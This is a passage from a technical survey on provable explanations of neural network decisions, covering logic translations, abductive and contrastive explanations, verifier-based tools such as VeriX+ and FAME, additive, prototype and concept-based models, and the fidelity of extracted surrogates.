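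Preto and Finger use Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any truth value between 0 and 1. "Not X" has the value 1 − x, and "X or Y" has the value x + y, cut off at 1. Formulas built from these operations can express piecewise linear functions, but only with whole-number coefficients. To express fractional coefficients, they add side conditions that must have the value 1. For x/3, they introduce a new variable Z and require that "Z or Z or Z" has the same value as X. They also limit z to at most 1/3, because otherwise, when x = 1, z could be 0.5 and the sum would still be cut off at 1.

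The network's inputs must lie between 0 and 1, and its outputs are clipped to the same range. Hidden neurons can have larger values, so the translation rescales them. In the small network, b = ReLU(x1 + x2) can reach 2, so the translation halves b and doubles its outgoing weights, from −0.2 to −0.4 and from 0.1 to 0.2, which keeps the network's output unchanged. The translation then gives each neuron its own formula and uses short linking formulas to pass the neuron's value to the next layer.

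The resulting formulas are compact because they keep the network's structure and do not spell out which combinations of neuron states can occur, which is what makes a list of regions so long. Finding out whether a certain output is possible still requires a solver to search through the combinations. The translation cannot make this search easy in general, because any fast method for answering such questions about the formulas would also verify networks quickly.

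Preto and Finger acknowledge that people may not be able to read large formulas, and they see formal verification as the more immediate use. Their program replaces weights with fractions of limited size where necessary, so its output can describe a slightly different network from the original.

### Reading a million regions

A list of regions can be much longer than the network it describes. An ACAS Xu network has 13,305 weights and biases. Each region needs a formula for each of five scores, and each formula has five coefficients and a constant, so a region takes 30 numbers. Listing 39,835 regions takes about 1.2 million numbers, 90 times as many as the network has, not counting the inequalities. Reading the full list won't help someone who can't interpret the weights. A decision tree can hold the same information, but it doesn't reduce the number of regions.

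A network can also have many regions without doing anything complicated. Wei and colleagues trained networks on the "two moons" dataset, 200 points that form two interlocking crescents. A person can separate the crescents with one curved line. After 5,000 rounds of training, a network with four skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, had 21,263 regions, over a hundred for every data point. The same network without those connections had 7,026. Most of the regions must contain no data, and many neighbouring ones may have almost the same formula, but an exact list still includes each one separately.

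Single entries are easier to read. If an aircraft network gives strange advice for one input, an engineer can look at the region around it, see which inputs get the same formula and find out how far away the nearest change in advice is. The engineer needs only that one region, and can compute it directly from the network's weights once the neuron states are known. The complete list is needed for questions about all inputs, such as how much of the input space gets a certain answer or whether an unwanted output occurs anywhere.

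A program has to answer those questions, but a person has to think of them first. The ties in the small network were easy to notice because the table has only six rows. In a table with six million rows, someone would have to suspect that ties exist and search for them. Hyperlyve avoids this problem because its users already know which two conditions every region must meet, so they only need to read the final verdict and any counterexamples. For a network without a specification, the list fully describes its behaviour on the chosen inputs but doesn't show which facts about that behaviour matter.

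## Provable explanations of traffic-sign and digit classifications

A complete list of regions describes a network's behavior on all inputs, but people often want to explain a single decision, such as why the network classified a certain traffic sign as a 30 mph limit. The linear region around that image has an exact formula, but a slight change to the image can move it into another region with a different formula. Another kind of explanation is a set of input features, such as pixels, that guarantee the decision when held fixed, however the remaining features vary within a chosen perturbation region.

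### Features that fix a decision and features that change it

Take an input x, the network's decision f(x) and a perturbation region R around x.

- A set of features S is *sufficient* if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in R that has the same values as x on S. An *abductive explanation* is a minimal sufficient set, so freeing any one of its features breaks the guarantee.
- A set of features T *can change the decision* if f(x′) ≠ f(x) for some x′ in R that has the same values as x outside T. A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of this kind.

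The four-neuron network from the first section predicts class 1 at (1, −1). Suppose each coordinate may move by up to 1.75, so x1 lies between −0.75 and 2.75, and x2 between −2.75 and 0.75. From the list of regions, we know the network predicts class 1 exactly where x1 > x2 and 3x1 > 7x2. With x2 fixed at −1, both conditions hold for every allowed x1, so {x2} is sufficient. Fixing only x1 is not enough, because x2 can rise to 0.75. At (1, 0.75), a = 0.25 and b = 1.75, so c = 0 and d = 0.05, and the network predicts class 2. This input is also a counterexample when nothing is fixed, so {x2} is minimal and is the only abductive explanation. It is also the only contrastive explanation, since changing x1 alone never changes the decision.

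Both kinds of explanation depend on the size of the region. In the next table, a tie between the two scores counts as a change of decision.

| Each coordinate may move by | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| less than 1 | the empty set | none |
| 1 to 1.42 | {x1} and {x2} | {x1, x2} |
| 1.43 to 1.99 | {x2} | {x2} |
| 2 or more | {x1, x2} | {x1} and {x2} |

A *hitting set* of a family of sets shares at least one member with every set in the family. Each column determines the other because the abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa.

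This follows from the definitions. Suppose S is sufficient and T can change the decision. They must share a feature, because otherwise we could change the decision by altering T while keeping S fixed, and S would not be sufficient. So every sufficient set hits every contrastive explanation. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, the features outside S can change the decision, so they include a contrastive explanation that S misses. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and the minimal ones are the abductive explanations. Similarly, if T cannot change the decision, the features outside T are sufficient and include an abductive explanation that T misses, so the contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the abductive ones.

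*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features, where the abductive explanations are {x1} and {x2, x3}. The contrastive explanations must then be {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}, so changing the decision requires changing x1 and at least one of the other two features.

### Deleting features one at a time

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) applied these ideas from logic to neural networks. Its basic algorithm starts with every feature fixed. It then frees each feature in turn and uses a solver to check whether the features still fixed guarantee the decision. If they don't, it fixes that feature again. One pass is enough, for the same reason as with the neuron patterns for digits.

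The order in which an algorithm tests the features can affect the explanation it returns. If each input of the small network may move by 1.2, an algorithm that tests x1 first frees it and then has to keep x2, so it returns {x2}. If it tests x2 first, it returns {x1}.

Ignatiev and colleagues used networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons and let free features take any value. On twelve tabular datasets with 9 to 32 features, the minimal sets contained 60.5% of the features on average. Some were much shorter. In a dataset of US Congress members' records on 16 votes, three to five of one Republican's votes were enough to guarantee the label "Republican" in each of four separately trained networks. For networks that tell two handwritten digits apart, explanations took 53 seconds to compute on average and contained 64% of the 784 pixels, or about 500.

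A minimum set, the smallest of all sufficient sets, is harder to find. The algorithm for it makes use of hitting sets:

1. Propose the smallest set of features that hits every set recorded so far. At the start, this is the empty set.
2. Ask the solver whether the proposed set is sufficient. If it is, stop.
3. Otherwise, take the solver's counterexample, record the set of features in which it differs from the original input, and return to step 1.

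When the small network's coordinates can move by 1.75, the solver may reject the empty proposal by returning (1, 0.75), which differs from the original input only in x2. The algorithm then proposes {x2}, which passes. The result is always a minimum sufficient set, because every sufficient set must contain at least one element of each recorded set, and the algorithm has proposed the smallest set that does.

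The two tasks also differ in theoretical difficulty. Finding a minimal set takes one solver call per feature, though each call may be slow because finding a counterexample is NP-complete. Finding a minimum set can take exponentially many calls. The underlying problem in logic is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, and most computer scientists believe the class Σ₂ᵖ is harder than NP, so even an instant solver would probably not make the search fast.

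Computing minimum sets was hardly worth the extra time in these experiments. On the nine tabular datasets where both algorithms finished, a minimum set had on average 0.8 fewer features than a minimal one. For a hepatitis dataset, the average time per explanation rose from 0.06 seconds for a minimal set to 2.89 seconds for a minimum one. No minimum set was found for any digit image within an hour, and later work on images has used minimal sets instead.

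### Small changes instead of arbitrary ones

If free pixels can take any value, the solver has to check images that are mostly noise. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) instead lets each free pixel change by at most ε, set to 5% of the brightness range for MNIST digits and 0.5% for GTSRB, a collection of photographs of German traffic signs. It runs the deletion algorithm with Marabou as the solver. It also handles networks that output a number, by requiring the output to stay within a set distance of its original value. Wu, Wu and Barrett used this to explain a small network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the taxiway's centre line.

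Every failed attempt to delete a pixel from the explanation produces a counterexample, so each pixel that remains comes with an altered image that gets a different label. For a handwritten 1, Wu and colleagues could mark which pixels rule out an 8, a 5 or a 2. Many of these pixels lie in the black background, because the network relies on the absence of white there. For traffic signs, the explanations mostly stay inside the sign, but for some signs with dark symbols they cover the white background instead of the symbol.

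VeriX first measures how much the network's confidence changes when each pixel is deleted or inverted, then tries to free the least sensitive pixels first. Compared with a random order, this reduces the average explanation from 294 to 181 pixels for digits and from 384 to 357 for traffic signs. An explanation took about three minutes for a digit and 14 minutes for a sign.

The solver also affects the explanation's size. If it returns "unknown", VeriX keeps the pixel fixed, so the explanation is still sufficient but may not be minimal. With a faster solver that often returns "unknown", the average digit explanation grew from 181 to 331 pixels.

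Sampling is much faster, but it often gives wrong answers. Anchors, a well-known sampling method, looks for features that almost always preserve the decision when it randomly varies the rest. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, used a verifier to check Anchors' explanations. Only 25% were sufficient for digits, 17% for traffic signs and 3% for CIFAR-10 photographs. Anchors took about a second per image, whereas the provable explanations took two minutes for a digit and nearly three hours for a sign.

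### Testing many pixels together

It is unsound to test every pixel separately, in parallel, and free all those that pass. When each coordinate of the small network can move by 1.2, x1 and x2 each pass the test alone. But with both free, the input can reach (0, 0.2), where b = 0.2, d = 0.02 and the network predicts class 2. The problem is severe for images, because changing one pixel by 5% rarely changes the label, so nearly every pixel would pass.

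Boumazouza and colleagues point out that fixing features in parallel is safe. If freeing a pixel in addition to those already free allows a counterexample, that pixel must stay fixed however many others the program frees later. The program can therefore confirm many such pixels at once, but it must test pixels as a group before freeing them together.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use binary search to find which pixels can be freed. Their tool, VeriX+, splits the ordered list of pixels in half and tries to free the whole first half. If the proof succeeds, all those pixels stay free; if it fails, the tool splits that half again. It then treats the second half the same way. The result is the same as deleting pixels one by one in the same order. Binary search needs only two verifier calls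 if every pixel is irrelevant, but roughly one and a half times as many calls as one-by-one deletion if every pixel is needed.

Each call has to rule out every other class, and VeriX+ also speeds up failing calls by checking the most likely of these classes first. It improves the order of the pixels too. For each pixel, it uses bound propagation to compute a lower bound on the predicted class's score when only that pixel changes by ε, then starts with the pixels that have the highest bounds.

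| Network | VeriX: pixels | VeriX: time | VeriX+: pixels | VeriX+: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 187 | 92 s | 180 | 28 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 106 | 439 s | 101 | 42 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 529 | 615 s | 334 | 150 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 569 | 1,898 s | 356 | 251 s |

The new order makes the traffic-sign explanations over a third smaller but hardly changes the size of the digit explanations. The team suspects that the digit explanations were already close to the minimum size, but no one can check this at this scale. The averages leave out images whose label stays the same under every allowed change, since their explanation is the empty set.

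### A smaller network for most of the proofs

Bassan and colleagues save time by running most proofs on a smaller network, which they build by merging neurons that behave alike over the region. For each class, the smaller network returns a range that always contains the original network's score. If the predicted class's lowest possible score is higher than every other class's highest, the fixed features are sufficient for the original network too.

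If the ranges overlap, the program takes a counterexample from the smaller network and runs the original network on it. If the original also changes its decision, the feature has to stay in the explanation. Otherwise, the merging may have caused the failure, so the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

The paper illustrates this with a network that has three inputs between 0 and 1. At the input (0, 1, 1), the network predicts class 2, with a score of 46 against 15.

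| Fixed features | Network | Class 1 score | Class 2 score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | original | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | sufficient |
| 2 and 3 | three neurons merged into one | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | sufficient |
| 3 | three neurons merged into one | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | undecided |
| 3 | only two neurons merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | sufficient |

The fully merged network is enough to prove that features 2 and 3 together are sufficient, but proving that feature 3 is sufficient by itself requires the refined network. The example simplifies the merging step, which generally needs extra error terms.

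The method ends with the same explanation as one-by-one deletion, but takes 41% less time on digits, 36% less on CIFAR-10 photographs and 56% less on traffic signs. The difference is larger if the user stops early. After 100 seconds on a digit, both approaches give a sufficient explanation, but it averages 204 pixels with this method and 409 with the original network alone.

### Reusing work between solver calls

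Successive calls to the solver often differ by only one pixel, so it repeats much of its work. FaVeX, the tool De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban present in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2026), avoids some of this repetition. It starts each branch-and-bound search from the neuron splits of the previous one. To find a counterexample, it starts from the most promising input of the previous search and varies only the newly freed pixels. It also begins with binary search but switches to testing one pixel at a time after the first single pixel fails, because long runs of irrelevant pixels are rare from then on.

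On traffic signs, with a network of 100 ReLU neurons, binary search alone took 477 seconds per image. Reusing the splits reduced this to 275 seconds, restricting the counterexample search then reduced it to 55, and switching to single pixels reduced it to 30. Together, these changes made the search 16 times faster, with explanations of the same size. On a network with 20 ReLU neurons, the speed-up for signs was 13-fold. For digits, it was about threefold on both networks.

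These networks are tiny, but De Palma and colleagues also tried a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLU neurons, trained to make robustness proofs easier. With ε at 25% of the brightness range, the standard method took an average of four hours per image over three images. It kept 452 of the 784 pixels, each because the solver ran out of time, and found no counterexamples. The set is sufficient, but there is no evidence that it is minimal.

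They therefore propose a definition that allows for an imperfect solver. It sorts pixels into *invariants*, which can vary freely; *counterfactuals*, for which the solver finds a counterexample; and *unknowns*. When testing another pixel, the program lets the unknown pixels vary along with the invariants, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On the same three images, this took 74 minutes on average and produced 207 counterfactuals and 249 unknowns.

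Fixing all the counterfactuals and unknowns still guarantees the label. But a pixel can be a counterfactual without being necessary, since changing the label may also require changing unknown pixels. In the paper's nine-feature example, the solver timed out on feature 7. The standard method proves that feature 8 can vary freely, but the new method also lets feature 7 vary and so lists feature 8 as a counterfactual.

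### FAME's batch certificate

Boumazouza and colleagues use the bounds themselves to free many pixels in one step. For each rival class i, bound propagation yields a linear formula that limits how far class i can get ahead of the predicted class. Let b_i be the value of this formula at the original input, and let c_ij be the most that feature j can add to it within the region. All the features in a set A can go free together if, for every rival class i,

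b_i + (the sum of c_ij over all features j in A) ≤ 0.

Because this condition adds up the worst effects of all the features, it is sound for the whole group, unlike separate tests.

We can try it on the small network at (1, −1), letting each coordinate move by up to 1.2. The network predicts class 1 as long as c − d is positive, and over this square bound propagation gives c − d ≥ 0.44x1 − 0.65x2 − 0.47. At (1, −1), the right-hand side is 0.63. Moving x1 can lower it by at most 0.53, so x1 can be freed without changing the prediction. Freeing x2 alone is also safe, but the bound can't prove it, because moving x2 can lower the right-hand side by 0.78 and make it negative.

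The bound is loose because it covers inputs where both coordinates move. FAME, the team's tool, therefore limits how many features may change at once. If only one coordinate moves, the bound becomes c − d ≥ 0.4x1 − 0.6x2 − 0.12. The right-hand side is 0.88 at the original input. Changing x1 lowers it by at most 0.48 and changing x2 by at most 0.72, so it stays positive and either coordinate can be freed. This bound doesn't justify freeing both, because it doesn't cover joint changes.

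Choosing the largest group is a knapsack problem, because each freed feature uses up part of the margin over every rival class. With more than two classes, this is NP-hard. FAME instead builds the group one feature at a time. It compares features by the largest share of the margin each would use against any rival class, and adds the one for which that share is smallest. In a single round, this method produced a group within about ten pixels of the largest possible and was 9 to 12 times faster than the exact computation. After freeing a group, FAME calculates new bounds and looks for another.

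The certificate may not identify every irrelevant pixel, so the set FAME returns is sufficient but not necessarily minimal. The team runs VeriX+ on the remaining pixels to get a minimal set. Their averages are below.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 13.9 s | 225 pixels, 8.8 s | 224 pixels, 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 56.7 s | 122 pixels, 5.6 s | 114 pixels, 33.8 s |
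| Signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56.2 s | 333 pixels, 5.3 s | 333 pixels, 9.3 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185.0 s | 322 pixels, 7.4 s | 322 pixels, 138.1 s |

The abstract claims consistent gains in size and running time, but the explanations for the fully connected traffic-sign network grew by 6%, and the time for the fully connected digit network hardly changed. The headline 25-fold speed-up, from 185.0 seconds to 7.4, was on the last network. The pixel sets found in 7.4 seconds were not yet known to be minimal. VeriX+ took another 131 seconds to check them and removed no pixels on average, so the speed-up for minimal explanations is only about 1.3-fold.

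The baseline for digits is also doubtful. Wu and colleagues had reported an average of 180 pixels for VeriX+ on the fully connected digit network, but the FAME paper reports 280 for the same network and ε. For the convolutional digit network, Wu and colleagues had reported 101 and the FAME paper reports 160. The FAME paper does not explain the discrepancy. Compared with the original figures, FAME's explanations of digits are larger than those of VeriX+.

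FAME produced provable explanations for a larger network, ResNet-2B, on which VeriX+ consistently ran out of time or memory. This network classifies CIFAR-10 photographs of 1,024 pixels. A single round of the certificate freed fewer than six pixels. Repeated rounds took 32 minutes per image and freed 476 pixels on average, which left more than half the image in the explanation. The full method freed only 241 on average, although its additional step can only free more pixels, so the averages probably cover different images.

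### Objections and replies

A person can take in a list of four votes but not 300 scattered pixels. De Palma and colleagues concede that one of their standard explanations is "too large to be meaningful". Adding structure can make explanations easier to understand. The counterfactual pixels De Palma and colleagues found for one digit show a recognisable change into another digit. Wu and colleagues colour each pixel by the largest ε at which it can still be left unfixed, which makes the outline of a 0 visible. Decisions can also be explained in terms of concepts instead of pixels. Training on adversarial examples can make explanations smaller. When Wu, Li and colleagues trained a digit network this way, the share of correctly classified images that needed no fixed pixels rose from 4% to 52%, and the average number of fixed pixels for the rest fell from 177 to 128.

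The size of an explanation can also help detect errors, without anyone reading the explanation. For the normally trained digit network, explanations averaged 177 pixels when the answer was right and 399 when it was wrong. A simple classifier that combined explanation size with the network's confidence recognised errors with 82% accuracy on digits and 73% on traffic signs, where guessing would give 50%. But measuring explanation size requires a series of proofs for every image, while using the confidence alone requires no extra computation. Neither these figures nor the pictures show whether the explanations help people understand the network better, which Wu and colleagues leave to future work.

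The second objection is that an explanation presents one minimal set as the reason for a decision when there may be many others, in theory up to about 10^234 for 784 pixels. Ignatiev and colleagues' program removed pixels from the top left to the bottom right, so its explanations consisted mostly of the lower part of the image. These explanations were logically correct but reflected the order of deletion more than anything about the digit. A pixel outside the explanation may still matter to the network, just as {x1} is a valid explanation for the small network at 1.2 even though x2 has more influence on the scores.

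Ignatiev and colleagues suggest listing several explanations, or letting users state preferences, such as keeping bright pixels. The link between the two kinds of explanation offers a firmer answer, because a feature belongs to every abductive explanation exactly when changing it alone can change the decision. One solver call per feature therefore finds all the features that these explanations share. On the small network at 1.75, this identifies x2. For images with a small ε, though, few pixels can change the label alone, so often no pixel will be in every explanation.

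The third objection is that many of the inputs the guarantee covers will never occur. A pixel may be in the explanation only because of a noise pattern that no camera would produce. Limiting changes to ε removes the most extreme cases but not the noise. The limit also excludes ordinary variation. Moving a digit one pixel to the side changes some pixels from black to white, which is far more than 5%, so the guarantee does not cover the shifted image.

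A better reply is to add known facts about the inputs to the precondition, so that the solver ignores cases that violate them. Suppose we know that x2 is never positive in practice. At 1.75, fixing x1 is then enough to guarantee class 1, because the counterexample at x2 = 0.75 is ruled out, and {x1} becomes an abductive explanation alongside {x2}. This works well for tabular data, where a rule such as "retirement date is later than hiring date" is easy to write down. If such a rule has exceptions, the guarantee doesn't cover them. For photographs, nobody has a formula that separates realistic images from the rest, which is also why these networks lack a specification.

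## Explanations in terms of concepts, prototypes and additive parts

A provable explanation made of 300 pixels is correct but hard to read. To make explanations more readable, some researchers restrict the network so that short ones become easier to find and prove, though this may make the network less accurate. Others use larger units than pixels, such as image patches or words like "wheel", but an explanation in words depends on an unproved link between each word and the network's internal values.

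### Additive models

A *neural additive model* gives each feature its own small network with a single input, and adds up the results:

score(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

With two classes, the model predicts class 1 if the score is at least zero. Each fᵢ can be plotted as a curve, but the model can't represent interactions, such as debt mattering more when a loan applicant's income is low.

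Suppose the score is 10 and, within the perturbation region, changing feature A alone can lower it by at most 2, B by 3, C by 4 and D by 9. Freeing A, B and C together lowers the score by at most 9, so {D} is sufficient. If the deletion algorithm from the previous section frees D first, it can free nothing else and returns {A, B, C}, which is minimal but not minimum. Freeing features in order of increasing drop always gives a minimum explanation, because any other group of the same size lowers the score at least as much. Ordinary networks have no such fixed ranking, since the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others.

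*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) builds an algorithm on this idea. For each feature, a verifier repeatedly halves the range that contains the largest possible drop, until the drops are known precisely enough to rank. A binary search over the ranking then finds how many features must stay fixed. For n features, this search needs only about log n proofs about the whole model, whereas an ordinary network can require exponentially many. The ranking takes a separate search for every feature, but these searches can run in parallel and each involves only a tiny network.

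The table compares average explanation sizes and times with those of the deletion algorithm, which here frees the least sensitive features first.

| Dataset | Additive algorithm | Deletion algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| HELOC (home-equity loans) | 5.6 features, 318 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

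The abstract claims a substantial reduction in computation time, but the new algorithm was slower on HELOC. On the credit data, a good deletion order already gave explanations of almost minimum size.

People usually interpret additive models by plotting the curves from sampled points. To test this approach, Bassan and colleagues replaced each proof with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. Explanations took 5 to 7 seconds and were shorter, but the verifier could confirm only 31% of them on the credit data and 25% on HELOC. Sampling can miss the lowest point of a curve, which makes it seem safer to let a feature vary than it is.

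### When features interact

An additive model can include interactions if some of its small networks take two or more features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding a minimum explanation then becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for ordinary networks. This holds even if each small network is limited to some fixed number of features, but the theorem doesn't establish that it holds when the limit is two.

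In their example, three features can each be 0 or 1, and the score is f(x₁, x₂) + g(x₂, x₃). At the input (1, 0, 1), f is −2 and g is 3. If x₂ changes to 1, f becomes 3 and g becomes −2. The total is 1 either way, so x₂ can vary freely. But adding the worst value of f to the worst value of g gives −4 instead of the true worst case of 1, because x₂ can't be 0 in f and 1 in g at the same time.

One solution is to add up the drops anyway. This makes the test stricter, so any explanation that passes is sufficient but may contain more features than necessary. The program computes bounds on the drops and uses an optimisation solver to find the smallest set of features that passes. The other solution is to merge all small networks that share features into groups, so that no two groups have a feature in common. The groups' drops then add up exactly, and the result is a true minimum. This works only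 if the groups stay small, because the program has to compute a drop for every subset of features in a group.

Refaeli and colleagues tested both solutions on nine tabular datasets, using models with pairs of features. With the stricter test, explanations were smaller than those from two deletion algorithms on only four datasets. With small groups, they were smaller on all nine, though on California housing data the sizes were 15.7% and 15.8% of the features. The widest gaps were on HELOC and German credit data. Some average times for the deletion algorithms on these datasets are close to 3,600 seconds, which suggests that many runs reached a one-hour limit before they had removed everything they could. The paper reports that the small-group method was slower only on California housing, but its table shows that it was also slower on diabetes data.

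Restricting the interactions to small groups reduced accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points compared with models that include every pair, and three models improved. Larger interactions can improve accuracy, but they make the proofs harder. On bike-sharing data, accuracy rose from 91.6% with pairs to 93.0% with groups of four interacting features, but the method no longer finished on every input.

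### Counterfactuals that hold for a region

A contrastive explanation guarantees only that changing its features can change the decision. Someone who was refused a loan would also want to know which values to aim for, and whether the new decision would still hold after other changes.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, present a counterfactual that lists the features to change, their new values, and the features that must keep their original values. All remaining features can then vary without affecting the new class.

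Take a classifier that outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 or if x₃ is 1, and 0 otherwise. At (1, 0, 0) it outputs 0. The contrastive explanations are {x₂} and {x₃}. The corresponding counterfactuals are more specific:

- Change x₂ to 1 and keep x₁ at 1. The output is then 1 whatever x₃ is.
- Change x₃ to 1. The output is then 1 whatever x₁ and x₂ are.

The features to change are always the same as in a contrastive explanation. To find the rest, the program takes an altered input with the new class and computes an abductive explanation for it. The program never needs to try freeing the changed features, because if one of them were unnecessary, we could restore its original value and still get the new class, so the contrastive explanation would not have been minimal.

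The guarantee adds nothing when the counterfactual covers only a single point. For example, the four-neuron network from the first section predicts class 1 at (1, −1), and raising x₂ to 0.75 changes the class to 2. But if x₁ then rises to 2.75, the class returns to 1. With changes of up to 1.75 allowed, x₁ must therefore stay fixed, so the counterfactual covers only (1, 0.75).

The team explained 3,755 predictions by small ReLU networks trained on 21 tabular datasets. The counterfactuals changed 2.1 features on average and took 0.3 seconds each. However, they fixed about 20 other features, and 22% of them covered only one point. Choosing new values further from the class boundary reduced that share to 12% and left 22% of the features free on average.

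DiCE, a popular tool that returns one altered input without a guarantee, changed about as many features. The abductive explanations that Ignatiev and colleagues computed for DiCE's results also left 22% of the features free. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the abductive step, which works with any counterfactual tool. In 9% of cases, though, the abductive explanation omitted a feature that DiCE had changed, so that change was unnecessary.

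### Prototypes

Unlike most tabular features, pixels don't have names. A *prototype network* explains its decisions by comparing parts of an image with training examples. ProtoPNet, the best-known design, represents each patch of an image as a vector and compares these vectors with stored prototypes, which are patches from training images that are typical of their class. A prototype's activation is its similarity to the best-matching patch, and each class score is a weighted sum of the activations.

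ProtoPNet shows users a fixed number of the best matches, which may not be enough to determine the class. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) computes how many are needed. Suppose prototypes A and B count towards class 1, C and D count towards class 2, all with weight 1, and their activations are 5, 3, 2 and 1. If we know only that A has the highest activation, at 5, then C and D could also be as high as 5, and class 2 could win. If we also know that B comes second, at 3, then class 1 scores 8 and class 2 scores at most 6. These two facts guarantee class 1, and the proof needs no solver.

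Explanations can also use individual patches. A patch's distance to one prototype limits its distance to many others. For example, if a patch is at distance 1 from prototype A, and A is at distance 5 from B, then the patch is between 4 and 6 from B. Soria and colleagues extend an earlier version of this method to networks that measure similarity differently. In PIP-Net, a patch's similarities to all prototypes add up to 1, so a similarity of 0.9 to one prototype leaves at most 0.1 for the rest.

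The table shows how many of the highest activations an explanation needed on average.

| Network | 102 kinds of flower | Cat and dog breeds | 200 bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 199 | 99 | 314 |
| PIP-Net | 135 | 131 | 18 |
| TesNet | 295 | about 16 | 58 |
| Gaussian prototypes | 257 | 63 | 95 |
| ProtoPool | not trained | not trained | 67 |

The figure of 16 for TesNet is an estimate from its reported relative size of 4.4%, assuming that it has as many prototypes as ProtoPNet. A method that starts from the prototypes relevant to the predicted class reduced PIP-Net's explanations to 103 for flowers and 30 for pets. The paper describes PIP-Net's explanations as the smallest on every dataset, but TesNet's appear to be smaller for pets.

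For flowers, ProtoPNet has about ten prototypes per class, so showing ten matches falls far short of the 199 needed on average. Patch-based explanations were often longer still, with 7,869 statements for ProtoPNet on pets under the simple distance rule. On birds, TesNet and the Gaussian network ran out of time with these methods. The team prefers to compare sizes as a share of the largest possible explanation. PIP-Net's patch explanations for flowers are only 0.2% by that measure, but a person would still have to read 250 statements.

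The proof guarantees the class for any image with the stated similarities. It does not establish why the network treats two patches as similar, which could be because of colour, texture or shape.

### Concepts

Additive and prototype networks have to be designed for the purpose. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, explain existing image classifiers in words, with CLIP as a translator. CLIP represents images and text as vectors in the same space. The method has four steps:

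1. Use CLIP to convert dozens of captions, such as "a photo of a wheel", into vectors. Their average gives a direction for the concept "wheel".
2. Convert the classifier's internal vector for an image into CLIP's space with a learned linear map. The angle between this vector and the concept's direction gives the concept's strength, which can be negative.
3. Erase chosen concepts by changing the vector until their strengths are zero. The team's own method makes the smallest change that leaves the strengths of all other concepts in the vocabulary as they were. They also tried two published methods.
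4. Convert the edited vector back with a second linear map and run the rest of the classifier on it.

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the predicted class no matter which other concepts are missing. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that changes the predicted class when erased. To explain a set of images, such as all trucks that the classifier gets wrong, the program finds explanations for each image and counts how many images share each one.

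The team applied this to CLIP itself, ResNet18 and VGG19, using photographs of animals and vehicles as well as satellite images. For trucks that ResNet18 misclassified, erasing "civic" changed the answer in 75% of the images, "van" in 65% and "taxi" in 55%. When VGG19 mistook deer for cars, erasing "traffic", "parking", "van" or "bus" changed the answer in every image. Other explanations made less sense, such as "fairy" and "coal", which were two of the most common for CLIP's correct answers on satellite images of annual crops.

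For each of the four image sets in the main results, five explanations covered every image under at least one erasure method. But the team had left out images whose class stayed the same even when it erased the whole vocabulary of 150 to 300 concepts, so the full coverage applies only to images that the vocabulary can explain.

This method runs the rest of the network on edited vectors, without a verifier, to determine exactly whether a particular erasure changes the class. An abductive explanation must hold for every combination of the other concepts, but the program checks only the case where all of them are erased. That check is enough if restoring a concept never moves the network away from its original class.

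Canizales and colleagues tested this assumption by restoring up to ten random concepts, one at a time. The class stayed the same in 53% to 99% of the tests, depending on the image set. They take this as probabilistic support, but a single failure shows that an explanation does not guarantee the class for that image.

They also prove that contrastive explanations do not depend on the assumption. However, the proof uses a definition of minimality that requires checking every smaller set, while two of their three search algorithms remove concepts only one at a time. Suppose erasing three concepts together changes the class, erasing any two of them does not, and erasing one particular concept of the three does. These algorithms would stop at three, so their results may not be minimal.

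The link between words and the network is even less certain. As with the feature rules for TaxiNet, only labelled data can show whether a word fits, so the team checked the words with separate concept detectors trained on labelled images. On images with wheels, erasing "wheels" lowered the detector's score only from 0.92 to 0.79. For VGG19, converting the vector to CLIP's space and back without erasing anything lowered the score for "horns" from 0.99 to 0.44. A predicted class that stays the same after "wheels" is erased may still depend on wheels, and one that changes may have done so because the conversion damaged something else.

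For loan or medical records, where the features already have names, an additive model with a few interactions looks like the better choice if it is accurate enough for the task, because proofs about it cover every step from the named features to the decision. For photographs, concept explanations are more useful as hypotheses. If the concepts "taxi" and "van" seem to make a model misclassify trucks, an engineer can collect new pictures of trucks with and without such vehicles nearby and compare the error rates.

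## Rules and decision trees extracted from networks, and how far they match

Researchers can explain a whole network, rather than single decisions, by imitating it with a readable model such as a list of rules or a decision tree. They call this model a *surrogate* and its agreement with the network *fidelity*. A surrogate with low fidelity does not describe the network accurately, so it matters how researchers established its fidelity.

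### Measured, statistical and certified fidelity

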